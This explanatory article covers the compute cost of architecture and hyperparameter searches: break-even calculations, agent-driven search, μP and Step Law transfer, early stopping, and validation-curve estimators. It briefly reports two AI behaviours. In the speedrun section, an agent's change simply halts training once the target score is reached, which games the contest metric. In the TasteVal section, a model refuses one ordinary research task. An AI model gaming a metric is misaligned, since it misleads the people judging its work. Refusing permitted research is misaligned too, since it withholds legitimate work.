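Training the best designs in full adds little compute. The MnasNet team did this for 15 designs, and even at 300 epochs each, it would have increased the search's compute by only about a tenth. The size of the average design matters more, since designs twice as large as EfficientNet-b0 would double the break-even point. The calculation also attributes the whole 1.8-fold gain to the search, which is generous because people had designed the building blocks that the search combined, and the MnasNet team had based its reference layer counts and widths on a hand-designed network, MobileNetV2.

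The break-even point depends most on the target score. Each trial in the search ran for 5 epochs, while the run it was meant to improve took only 4 to match AlexNet. But few people would stop training EfficientNet-b0 at that score. The larger EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs, at 0.70 billion FLOPs per image, to match ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015. If the search gave the same 1.8-fold gain for that target, it would break even after about 400 runs.

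Nobody has counted the training runs. Patterson and colleagues note that by 2021 developers had copied the code for EfficientNet and a related family of object detectors more than 4,000 times on GitHub, but some of those developers may have trained many models and others none. The search has therefore plausibly saved as much compute as it used if the target is ResNet-50's score, but there is little reason to think it has if the target is AlexNet's.

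A count of training runs also leaves out the compute saved when people use the finished model. EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion FLOPs to classify an image, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50, and is slightly more accurate. On the same assumptions, the search took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the savings would equal that after roughly 16 billion images. Large online services could classify that many without retraining the model.

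### The Evolved Transformer

Estimates of a search's compute can be far off. In 2019, David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang at Google used an evolutionary search to improve the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The search trained about 15,000 variants for a total of 979 million steps, dropping most early. The result, the Evolved Transformer, translated from English to German slightly better than the original.

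In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that this search would have emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide on ordinary GPUs in an average data center. By their figures, that is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. For this estimate, they took the time a large Transformer needs for one training step on eight GPUs and multiplied it by 979 million.

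Patterson and colleagues, who included all three of the search's developers, put the actual emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower. To save compute, the search tested each idea on a smaller model rather than a large Transformer, which meant 2.3 times less work per step, and used batches an eighth of the size. Together, these differences reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7. The rest of the gap comes from where the search ran.

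| Estimate | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Large model, GPUs, average US data center | 284 tons |
| Small model and small batches, same GPUs and data center | 15.2 tons |
| Small model and small batches, Google's chips and data center | 3.2 tons |

Only the factor of 18.7 concerns compute. The remaining factor of about 5 reflects more efficient chips and a data center with less overhead, which change the energy used but not the number of operations.

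Strubell and colleagues came close to the right search time for Google's chips. Their paper also gives a figure for those chips of 32,623 hours, based on the speed of the smaller model, and Patterson and colleagues calculated 32,633. But Google had not published how much power the chips drew, so Strubell and colleagues gave emissions only for the GPUs, and for that estimate they had assumed the larger model. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered across several parts of the original paper.

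The two groups' figures also raised the question of what to compare a search's emissions with. Strubell and colleagues had listed the 626,155 pounds of emissions in a table under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", and press reports then treated the figure as the emissions from training a single model. Patterson and colleagues objected that developers don't repeat an architecture search each time they train a model. They search once for a type of problem and a set of possible designs, and then anyone can use the result. Patterson and colleagues compared this to using a supercomputer to design a better light bulb, where it would be wrong to attribute all of the simulation's emissions to each bulb.

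That objection is right as far as it goes, but whether a search repays its compute still depends on the runs that follow. Patterson and colleagues give enough data to check. The search took 2.91 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a large Transformer for translation takes 1.61 × 10¹⁹, and an Evolved Transformer of the same accuracy takes 1.03 × 10¹⁹. The break-even point is therefore

N = 2.91 × 10²¹ / (1.61 × 10¹⁹ − 1.03 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 500 runs

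The search used 7,500 kilowatt-hours. It takes about 750 training runs to save that much energy, because the Evolved Transformer uses Google's chips a little less efficiently and saves only 10 kilowatt-hours per run. If the search had used 18.7 times as much compute, as the original estimate assumed, it would have taken more than 9,000 runs to save as many FLOP as the search used.

However, one large training run was enough to make up for the search. Google used the Evolved Transformer for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Training Meena took nearly 40 times as much compute as the search. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the better architecture saved 48.5 tons of emissions in that run, about 15 times what the search emitted. This implies that Meena would have used 1.5 times as much energy with an ordinary Transformer. The ratio was only 1.3 in the translation test on Google's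 chips. Using that ratio lowers the saving to about 32 tons, which is still ten times the search's emissions.

Some search compute has to be spent again for each new dataset, though. Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of LISA, a sentence-analysis model that Strubell had helped develop. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours. The whole project took 4,789 runs and about 240,000 GPU-hours, and nobody who reuses the model has to repeat that work. But Strubell and colleagues estimated that adapting it to a new dataset would take another 24 runs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Each user would have to repeat that tuning, so its compute belongs in C_new and not in S. An architecture that trains faster but needs more tuning on each new dataset could save no compute overall.

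### Primer and the choice of baseline

A year after their first paper, many of the same researchers made a broader claim in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that architecture search is a net gain if people train the resulting model "more than a few times", and that people often reuse such models hundreds or thousands of times. Training the Evolved Transformer a few times on translation would not have saved enough compute to make up for the search. A few times was nearly enough for their other example, Primer, a later variant of the Transformer, although the number needed depends on which model Primer is compared with.

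*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched directly for designs that learn as much as possible from a fixed amount of training compute. The search tested about 25,000 programs at an average of 1.1 TPUv2-hours each, then retrained the best 100 for 24 hours each, for a total of about 30,000 TPUv2-hours. A TPUv3, the next generation, trains a large Transformer about 1.8 times as fast, so the search would have taken roughly 16,000 TPUv3-hours. So et al. then trained the resulting design, also called Primer, and two older designs to the same perplexity (lower is better), each with about 500 million parameters. The break-even points below follow from the three designs' training times.

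| Baseline | Perplexity | Baseline, TPUv3-hours | Primer, TPUv3-hours | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 13.25 | 15,700 | 3,800 | 1.4 |
| T5++ | 13.25 | 4,600 | 3,800 | 20 |
| T5++ | 12.69 | 16,500 | 8,300 | 2 |

T5 is a Transformer that Google published in 2019, and T5++ adds three improvements that other researchers had already found. Someone who already uses those improvements saves much less compute by switching to Primer at the easier target. The saving is large again at the harder target, partly because T5++ had trained for a million steps and was improving slowly by the end. David So and colleagues warn that one can "game" such comparisons by training the baseline for longer than necessary. They copied the published T5 training setup exactly to avoid choosing a length that favored Primer, but the warning applies to any break-even point for a model of fixed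 size.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, in which an AI agent does the searching. According to SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented chips, the agent by default edits a file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU and checks how well the model predicts new text. The agent keeps changes that help, discards the others and repeats.

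Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. The time to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on the leaderboard for nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models cheaply. Leaderboard runs are timed on a server with eight H100s, so each run now takes 1.76 fewer GPU-hours.

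The compute used by the search depends on the hardware that ran the 700 experiments. The reported figures don't quite fit the default setup, in which one GPU completes at most 12 five-minute runs an hour. At that rate, 700 runs would take at least 58 hours, which is longer than the reported two days. Karpathy may have used more chips or shorter runs, or the two days may be approximate. The table gives the break-even point for two possibilities, both assuming H100s.

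| Assumption | Search, GPU-hours | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 700 five-minute runs on one GPU | 58 | 33 |
| Two days on a server with eight GPUs | 384 | 218 |

Neither figure includes the agent's compute, which was probably small. When SkyPilot ran a larger version of the experiment, with about 910 experiments on 16 GPUs over eight hours, it estimated costs of about $260 for the GPUs and $9 for the agent's use of Claude.

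Some critics said that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of automated methods that includes architecture search. Karpathy replied that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", since his agent can write any code it likes and learn from earlier experiments. Autoresearch does break even much sooner than the search for EfficientNet-b0, but the size of the trials explains a lot of the difference. An autoresearch trial used between 0.6% and 4% of the compute of the run it was meant to improve, while an EfficientNet trial used about 125% of the compute of a run to AlexNet's score. (Other ways to make trials cheaper come up in the next section.)

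Small trials are worth their compute only if their results carry over to larger models. Karpathy expects AI companies to have groups of agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. If the 11% saving held at any size, the search would save as much compute as it used after 480 to 3,100 GPU-hours of training with the new recipe. SmolLM3's main run took about 276,000 GPU-hours, so an 11% saving there would be about 30,000. But the SmolLM3 team had already tested more than a hundred changes of its own, and some of the agent's 20 changes might have added nothing.

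A search can also save as much compute as it uses and still have run too long. SkyPilot's version scored each experiment by its bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, after five minutes of training. The score fell from 1.003 to 0.974, and about three quarters of that improvement came from the first 200 experiments.

| Experiments | Bits per byte | Average improvement per experiment |
|---|---|---|
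| 1–200 | 1.003 → 0.981 | 0.00011 |
| 200–420 | 0.981 → 0.977 | 0.00002 |
| 420–560 | 0.977 → 0.975 | 0.00001 |
| 560–700 | 0.975 → 0.974 | 0.00001 |

The last 210 experiments produced almost no improvement. Even the improvements after experiment 420 may not be real. Three of the 16 GPUs were H200s, which complete more training steps in five minutes, and the same settings scored about 0.005 better on them than on the H100s. The 0.975 in the third row came from an H200. If the 0.977 before it came from an H100, the faster chip could account for the whole difference.

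The break-even rule applies to each extra experiment as well as to the whole search. Another experiment is worth running if the compute it is expected to save per run, multiplied by the number of future runs, exceeds the compute it uses. A developer who will train one small model should therefore stop early, while one about to train a very large model can justify hundreds of experiments for a small gain.

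### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, researchers proposed a way to measure how much improvement an AI agent can find for a given budget. They plot improvement against money spent for both the agent and human researchers. Agents tend to find the easy improvements cheaply and then stall, while people improve the result more steadily, so the agent's curve usually starts above the human one and later falls below it. The agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the curves cross, beyond which people achieve more than the agent. If agents outperformed people at every budget, the curves would never cross and the measure would no longer apply.

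The researchers illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set score as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since the score and hardware are fixed, each new record is an efficiency gain measured in time. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in 2026.

To estimate the human curve, the researchers interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The contestants recalled spending 142 hours on changes that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. The researchers also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from its code, and scaled the estimates up to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours per 1% for records since early 2025, or roughly $2,500 per 1% at $150 an hour.

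They then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. The two oldest models made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 saved about 1.5%, giving it an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 saved about 1%, giving it one of $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost. If people needed only $1,000 to save 1%, the horizons would fall to $120 and $160, and if they needed $10,000, the horizons would rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

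An expenditure horizon compares two ways of paying for an improvement, but the break-even rule is still needed to tell whether the improvement is worth its price. A 1% improvement that costs $2,500 is clearly not worth it on the speedrun itself. It frees eight chips for less than a second per run, which is worth about 0.4 cents at $2 per GPU-hour, so repaying the cost would take more than 600,000 runs. The work makes economic sense only if people use the ideas elsewhere, as many have done with Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the speedrun. The $2,500 improvement would break even once developers had spent about $250,000 on training with it. On a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which cost $5.6 million, it would save $56,000.

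Only improvements that carry over to training other models should count toward a search breaking even. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted those behind about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model reached the target score, which helps win the contest but doesn't help anyone train a different model.

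The speedrun also suggests that automation could raise the development multiplier. The two contestants mostly spent their own time, and each paid $3,000 to $4,000 for chips across all their records. For most of the agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. If agents take over more of this work, research spending will shift from salaries to compute, and M could rise even if improvements become cheaper to find.

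## How far can the search itself be made cheaper?

Developers do much of their tuning on models far smaller than the one they plan to release. A trial with 1% of the parameters and 1% of the training text takes 0.01% of the compute. But small trials help only if the settings that suit the small model (the proxy) also suit the large one (the target), or if developers can predict how the best settings change with size.

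### Copying settings from a small model

The best learning rate normally changes with a network's width, the number of values in each of its layers. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes a test on small images in which the best rate changed about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one.

A toy network with one input, one output and n values in between shows why:

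f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) · x

Under ordinary initialization, each u starts with a magnitude of around 1 and each v with a magnitude of around 1/√n, with random signs. The terms mostly cancel, and the sum is about 1 at any width. A training step then adds a small multiple θ of each u to the matching v, which adds θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) to the sum. These terms don't cancel because squares are never negative, so they add up to about θn. A step that moves the output by 0.1 at width 256 would move it by 3.2 at width 8,192.

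Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't solve the problem. The same step also adds θ times each v to the matching u, and the effect of that change does not grow with width. A rate low enough for the v's would leave the u's almost untrained, and in a wide Transformer the same would happen to the parameters that represent words.

A set of rules called maximal update parametrization, or μP, fixes this by rescaling each layer separately. In the toy network, the v's start at around 1/n, their learning rate is n times lower, and the rate for the u's is n times higher. The updates to the u's and the v's then each move the output by about θ at any width, so the best overall learning rate stays nearly the same. Developers can therefore tune a narrow network and copy its settings to a wide one.

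The researchers tested this on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by tuning a 40-million-parameter proxy. The search took 7% as much compute as pretraining the target. If that were all the development compute, M would be 1.07. The proxy was 168 times smaller than the target, so 7% is enough for about 12 full-length proxy runs or many more short ones. The large model reached a loss (prediction error) of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. But the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. The tuned model also used more precise arithmetic, because training had kept breaking down without it. These differences don't affect the 7% figure, but they make it harder to tell how good the copied settings were.

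The percentage depends on the size of the target model. For the 350-million-parameter BERT-large, the team ran 256 trials on a 13-million-parameter proxy. Those trials took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, so M would be 2, although the team also used them for a smaller BERT model.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Korean company Kakao, applied μP to a much larger target in *Let's Scale Step by Step*. Their mixture-of-experts model has 155 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens with the Muon optimizer. They trained a proxy with 3.3 billion active parameters at five learning rates on about 500 billion tokens, then extrapolated the trend in the best learning rate to 10 trillion tokens.

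Kim and colleagues write that the full run took about 98 times as much compute as the proxy runs combined, which would put tuning at 1%. The model sizes imply a larger share:

proxies: 5 × 6 × (3.3 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

target: 6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 5%. The factor of 98 fits a single proxy run, so the published comparison probably leaves out the other four. The team lacked the budget to test other learning rates at full size, so nobody knows whether the predicted rate was the best. Training was stable, and the model scored well for its compute.

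Other tests have found limits to μP. *Tensor Programs V* states that settings for preventing overfitting don't transfer, and that the others may not transfer to new data or tasks. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports poor transfer on longer runs with the standard form of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. Transfer worked when the amount of shrinking no longer depended on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), which covers models trained on records of user behavior, the best learning rate varied across model sizes by a factor of 2 with μP and a factor of 5 without it. But ordinary initialization gave a lower loss than μP at every size.

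### Predicting settings with a formula

Another approach is to find the best settings for many small models, fit a formula to them and extend it to larger ones. The largest published effort is by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, whose formulas are known as Step Law:

learning rate = 1.79 · N^−0.713 · D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 · D^0.571

N is again the number of parameters (here excluding those that represent words), and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens. Li and colleagues checked this case by training 120 models with different combinations of these settings. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest. A developer who ran that grid for a single model would have an M of 120, while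 one who used the formulas would need no trials for these two settings.

The whole study trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens and took nearly a million H800 GPU-hours, over a third of what DeepSeek-V3's final run took on the same type of chip. The formulas are public, so that compute can be spread across many developers. The data can also be reused, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a new law to roughly 3,000 of the same runs.

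Li and colleagues found that Step Law held up when they changed the shape of the model, used mixtures of experts, or trained on more code or Chinese text. With mixtures of experts, the loss stayed within 0.5% of the best, and with the new data it stayed within 0.25%. Later tests by other groups have been less favorable.

Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested the formulas on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, far below the original range of 60 million to a billion. The predicted learning rate was typically four times too high. In the first batch of experiments, the resulting loss was typically 3.6% above the best. A formula of the same form still fitted well, but with different constants. The study's 935 runs together used only about 0.2% of the compute needed to train a single billion-parameter model on 100 billion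 tokens, because the models were so small. Correcting the formula for models above its range would take far more compute.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted their own learning-rate formula for mixtures of experts. With ten times more data, Step Law doubles the learning rate, while their formula more than halves it. This is probably because Step Law also increases the batch size, which usually allows a higher learning rate, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed. A developer therefore can't take one setting from a published formula and ignore the other training settings used with it.

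They also compared their formula with μP on target models of 4 and 12 billion parameters. The models trained with the formula's learning rate did better on two multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. But fitting the formula took about 90% as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter target, assuming the team tried all seven of its learning rates at each of four model sizes and a similar share of each model's parameters was active.

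Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* that comparisons of these methods often leave out the compute used for fitting. They trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters and found that the best learning rate at large scale was higher than a simple power law predicts. They then calculated how much extra training a model would need to make up for a badly predicted rate. The predictions in the table come from training the full-size model on less data.

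| Compute for fitting, as a share of a full sweep | Extra training, ordinary learning rate | Extra training, effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 17% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The effective learning rate measures how much each step changes the parameters' direction, regardless of their magnitude. It follows a power law more closely, so a fit that takes little compute is enough. Even so, 13% of a sweep is a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues tried ten learning rates, so a full sweep takes as much compute as ten final runs, and 13% of it takes as much as 1.3 final runs.

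Their results also show that small errors in loss can matter, since making up a gap of 0.0066 took 17% more training. Step Law's error of 0.09% is a gap of about 0.002 if the loss is near 2. If the extra compute needed is proportional to the gap, making up that error would take roughly 5% more compute, although the two groups trained different models on different data.

New methods are the hardest case because nobody has worked out rules for tuning them yet. *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity* (2026) introduces an optimizer and compares it with AdamW (the usual choice for language models) and Muon. Existing rules automatically adjusted the settings of AdamW and Muon for a deeper model, but the researchers had to tune the new optimizer by hand. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning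 rate for MuonH, a variant of Muon, halved between 8 and 24 layers until researchers added a rule for depth. Existing rules can still work when the architecture changes. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) applies one to looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times, and using one base learning rate throughout raised the loss by at most 0.005.

### Stopping weak trials early

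Developers can also save compute by stopping trials that start badly. In successive halving, they train many settings briefly, keep the better half, train those for twice as long, and repeat until one is left. Suppose there are 16 settings and a full run takes 16 units of compute. If surviving trials continue from where they stopped, the search goes as follows.

| Round | Trials | Length of each trial by the end | Compute added |
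|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | | | 48 |

Training all 16 trials in full would take 256 units. The surviving trial also serves as the final run, so M falls from 16 to 3. If every round starts from scratch, as it must when the learning-rate schedule depends on run length, the total is 80 units and M is 5.

When the number of settings n is a power of two and each setting trains for 1/n of a full run in the first round, M is 1 + ½ log₂ n. A search over 1,024 settings would have an M of only 6, but it would discard half of them after less than 0.1% of a full run, when their ranking may mean very little.

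Zela, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Deep Learning*, measured how quickly rankings change. They ran a version of successive halving on image classifiers, keeping the best third and tripling the training time at each round. They calculated the rank correlation between rankings at different training times, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

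| | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 seconds | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 20 minutes | | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 1 hour | | | 0.86 |

Rankings of settings after 400 seconds of training predicted the rankings after 20 minutes well, but were almost no help in predicting the rankings after three hours. Selection probably explains part of this difference, since most of the settings that trained for three hours had already done well in shorter runs, and settings that perform similarly are harder to rank.

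Still, some reversals are real. Zela and colleagues trained three sizes of one network for three hours each, and the largest had the highest error, although it had done best in earlier work with much longer training. A search that stopped at three hours would have discarded the largest network. Optimizers can also change rank late in training, as a later section describes. The best learning rate, by contrast, changed only slightly with training time, so early stopping is safer for some settings than for others.

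Pausing trials instead of discarding them is more flexible. *Hyper-parameter Tuning under a Budget Constraint* (Lu, Chiang and Sha, 2019) describes an algorithm that does this. After every epoch, it predicts how each trial would progress and decides which one to train for the next epoch. It can resume a trial that started slowly if the leading trials stop improving. The prediction also accounts for the remaining budget, so the algorithm explores less as the budget runs out.

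### Choosing better experiments

A search also needs less compute if whoever runs it picks more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. An AI model or human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The model's score is a compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the compute the model needed.

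The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favors the experts, because it sets Opus's average over six attempts at each task against the best attempt by any expert. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, or about three per task. Opus refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the result.

If all of Olmo 3's development had needed 2.3 times less compute, M would have fallen from 5.6 to 3.0. That is almost certainly too optimistic, because the tasks fit on one GPU and have fast, reliable scoring, which much of the work on a large model lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether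 a small improvement was noise.

The multiplier leaves out the compute that the AI agents use. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and at most $100 of that was for the H100, so the agents cost more than the experiments. In SkyPilot's version of autoresearch, by contrast, the agent cost far less than the chips. More thinking seems to improve the choice of experiments, since Opus 5.0's multiplier rose as it generated more text. Some of the compute saved on training trials may therefore go to running the agents. Attempts by human experts were still far more expensive, averaging $9,123 including pay.

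The figure of 2.3 may soon be out of date. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so most of the gain comes from reaching good results with fewer GPU-hours. The models do this mostly by tuning or combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model check 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no original component in any of them or in the experts' submissions.

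A model would not need to run an experiment if it could predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The newest models' accuracy is about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the best that random variation allows.

### What stays expensive

Even if hyperparameter tuning took little compute, most development compute would remain. If tuning for Olmo 3 had taken 7% as much compute as the final runs, it would have used about 104,000 GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues counted 6.85 million GPU-hours for development, so tuning would have been 1.5% of that total.

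Rules for setting the learning rate don't help developers choose a data mixture, which takes separate proxy runs. In *LinMix* (2026), training 2,048 models of 60 million parameters took 1,400 GPU-hours in total, nearly as much as the 1,700 for one run of the 4-billion-parameter target. The reported experiments took about 34,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs.

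Post-training is also hard to tune on small models. *Tensor Programs V* warns that its method may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where overfitting matters more. In reinforcement learning, a small proxy model learns little from problems it can never solve. These later stages need many experiments. Development took more than 90% of the GPU-hours in every stage of Olmo 3 after pretraining.

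Small trials also miss problems that appear only at full size, like the one that forced the SmolLM3 team to restart its main run.

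## How can a score be reported together with the search that produced it?

A published score depends on how many trials came before it, however little compute each trial takes. The best of 50 trials will usually beat the best of 5, so a reader who sees only the best score can't tell how much came from the method and how much from the search. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) suggested publishing a curve instead of a single number, called expected validation performance (EVP). The paper shares some authors with *Green AI*, which included the number of experiments in its formula for the compute behind a result. The EVP curve shows the score that the best of n randomly chosen trials would get on average, for every n up to the number the developer ran. Validation scores are measured on examples that developers hold back from training and use to choose between trials. Developers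 already have these scores when a search ends, so the curve takes no extra training.

### From a list of trials to a curve

The method assumes random search. A program draws each setting at random from ranges fixed in advance and ignores the results of earlier trials. The scores are then independent draws from a single distribution. Let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all n of them do, so

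P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

If 80% of settings score 75 or less, the best of two trials has a 64% chance of scoring 75 or less, and the best of ten has an 11% chance.

Nobody knows F exactly. Dodge and colleagues replace it with the share of observed trials that scored v or less, which makes theirs a plug-in estimator. With B trials sorted from lowest to highest score, the estimated chance that the i-th score is the best of n is

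(i / B)ⁿ − ((i − 1) / B)ⁿ

EVP is the average of the scores, weighted by these chances. Suppose five trials score 60, 70, 72, 75 and 80. For n = 2, the calculation goes as follows.

| Score | Share of trials at or below it | Share squared | Chance of being the best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 72 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 75 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
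| 80 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Multiplying each score by its chance and adding the products gives 75.0. For n = 1, the same method gives the ordinary average, 71.4. For n = 5, it gives 78.1, lower than the 80 that the five trials reached.

### Is the estimate too low?

The shortfall arises because the plug-in method treats the five observed trials as the whole population and draws from them with replacement. Of the 25 possible ordered pairs, 5 pair a trial with itself, so the second draw adds nothing. At n = 5, about a third of the imagined searches never draw the 80.

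*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the plug-in estimate is too low on average whenever n is more than 1 and the scores vary. The paper's alternative averages the best score over every set of n different trials. Five trials make ten pairs, and the best score is 80 in four of them, 75 in three, 72 in two and 70 in one, so the estimate for n = 2 is 75.9. This estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many searches.

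A year later, the original team replied with *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They derived both estimators by counting sets of trials under different rules, and derived a third by allowing repeats but ignoring order. The table gives all three estimates for the five trials.

| n | Unbiased | Plug-in | Repeats allowed, order ignored |
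|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 |

Tang and colleagues found a case where the bias reverses a comparison, because it lowers one method's score more than the other's. They took real tuning results for two programs that sort news articles by topic, a simple network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and an LSTM. They fitted a smooth distribution to each set of scores, which gave them known true curves, and then simulated thousands of searches. The LSTM is harder to tune but better after enough trials. In searches of 25 trials, the LSTM's true curve was above the MLP's from n = 20 onward, but the plug-in estimates were on average higher for the MLP.

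In their 2021 reply, Dodge and colleagues do not dispute the bias, but they argue that an estimator that is right on average can still be further off in a single search than a biased one. In simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased estimator varied most from search to search, and the plug-in estimator had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. They also ran 100 trials each of a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a simpler linear model on a task of judging the sentiment of sentences. With all 100 trials, every estimator put the CNN ahead. When they repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of those trials, the unbiased estimator wrongly put the linear model ahead most often. They recommend the plug-in estimator.

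That result is narrow. The experiment set n equal to the number of trials in the sample, in which case the unbiased estimate is simply the highest score found. So it mostly shows that comparing the two best scores, as researchers ordinarily do, is less reliable than comparing averages that draw on the whole search. It also covers only one pair of models. With 100 trials, the three curves are nearly the same over most of their length, so running 100 trials does more to improve an estimate for n = 20 than the choice of formula does.

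### How many trials a comparison needs

In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) showed that which trials happen to be sampled can matter more than the choice of estimator. They took two samples of 25 trials each from the same MLP and LSTM results. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials by the plug-in estimate and after 13 by the unbiased one. In the other, both estimates put the MLP ahead throughout. Neither estimator's curve showed that the samples were too small.

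Researchers usually measure such uncertainty with the bootstrap, which involves redrawing many samples from the observed trials and recording how much the result varies. It works badly for maximums because no redrawn sample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

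Lourie and colleagues instead start with upper and lower limits on F that hold for all scores at once with a chosen confidence. Raising both limits to the n-th power gives limits on the distribution of the best of n scores, which in turn give limits on its median. They prefer the median to the mean because it is easy to interpret (half of all searches do better) and a very rare extreme score has little effect on it.

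This rigor requires more trials. In tests by Lourie and colleagues, putting a useful upper limit on the best score from n trials at 80% confidence took about 6.25n trials, so 48 trials are enough for n up to about 8. The limit is about 8 because, after 48 trials, roughly one setting in twelve could still beat everything seen so far, and a new search of eight trials would then have an even chance of finding one. Clear differences can still be detected with 48 trials. Using that many for each model, Lourie and colleagues found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3, a language model from Microsoft, beats its predecessor DeBERTa at every search budget.

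A search can also be long enough to find good settings but too short to rank methods. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied programs that learn to control robots or play games from recorded data. They ran up to about 200 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset, using nearly a million GPU-hours. On the robot-like tasks, most of the improvement in score came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari games, by contrast, the ranking mostly settled after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

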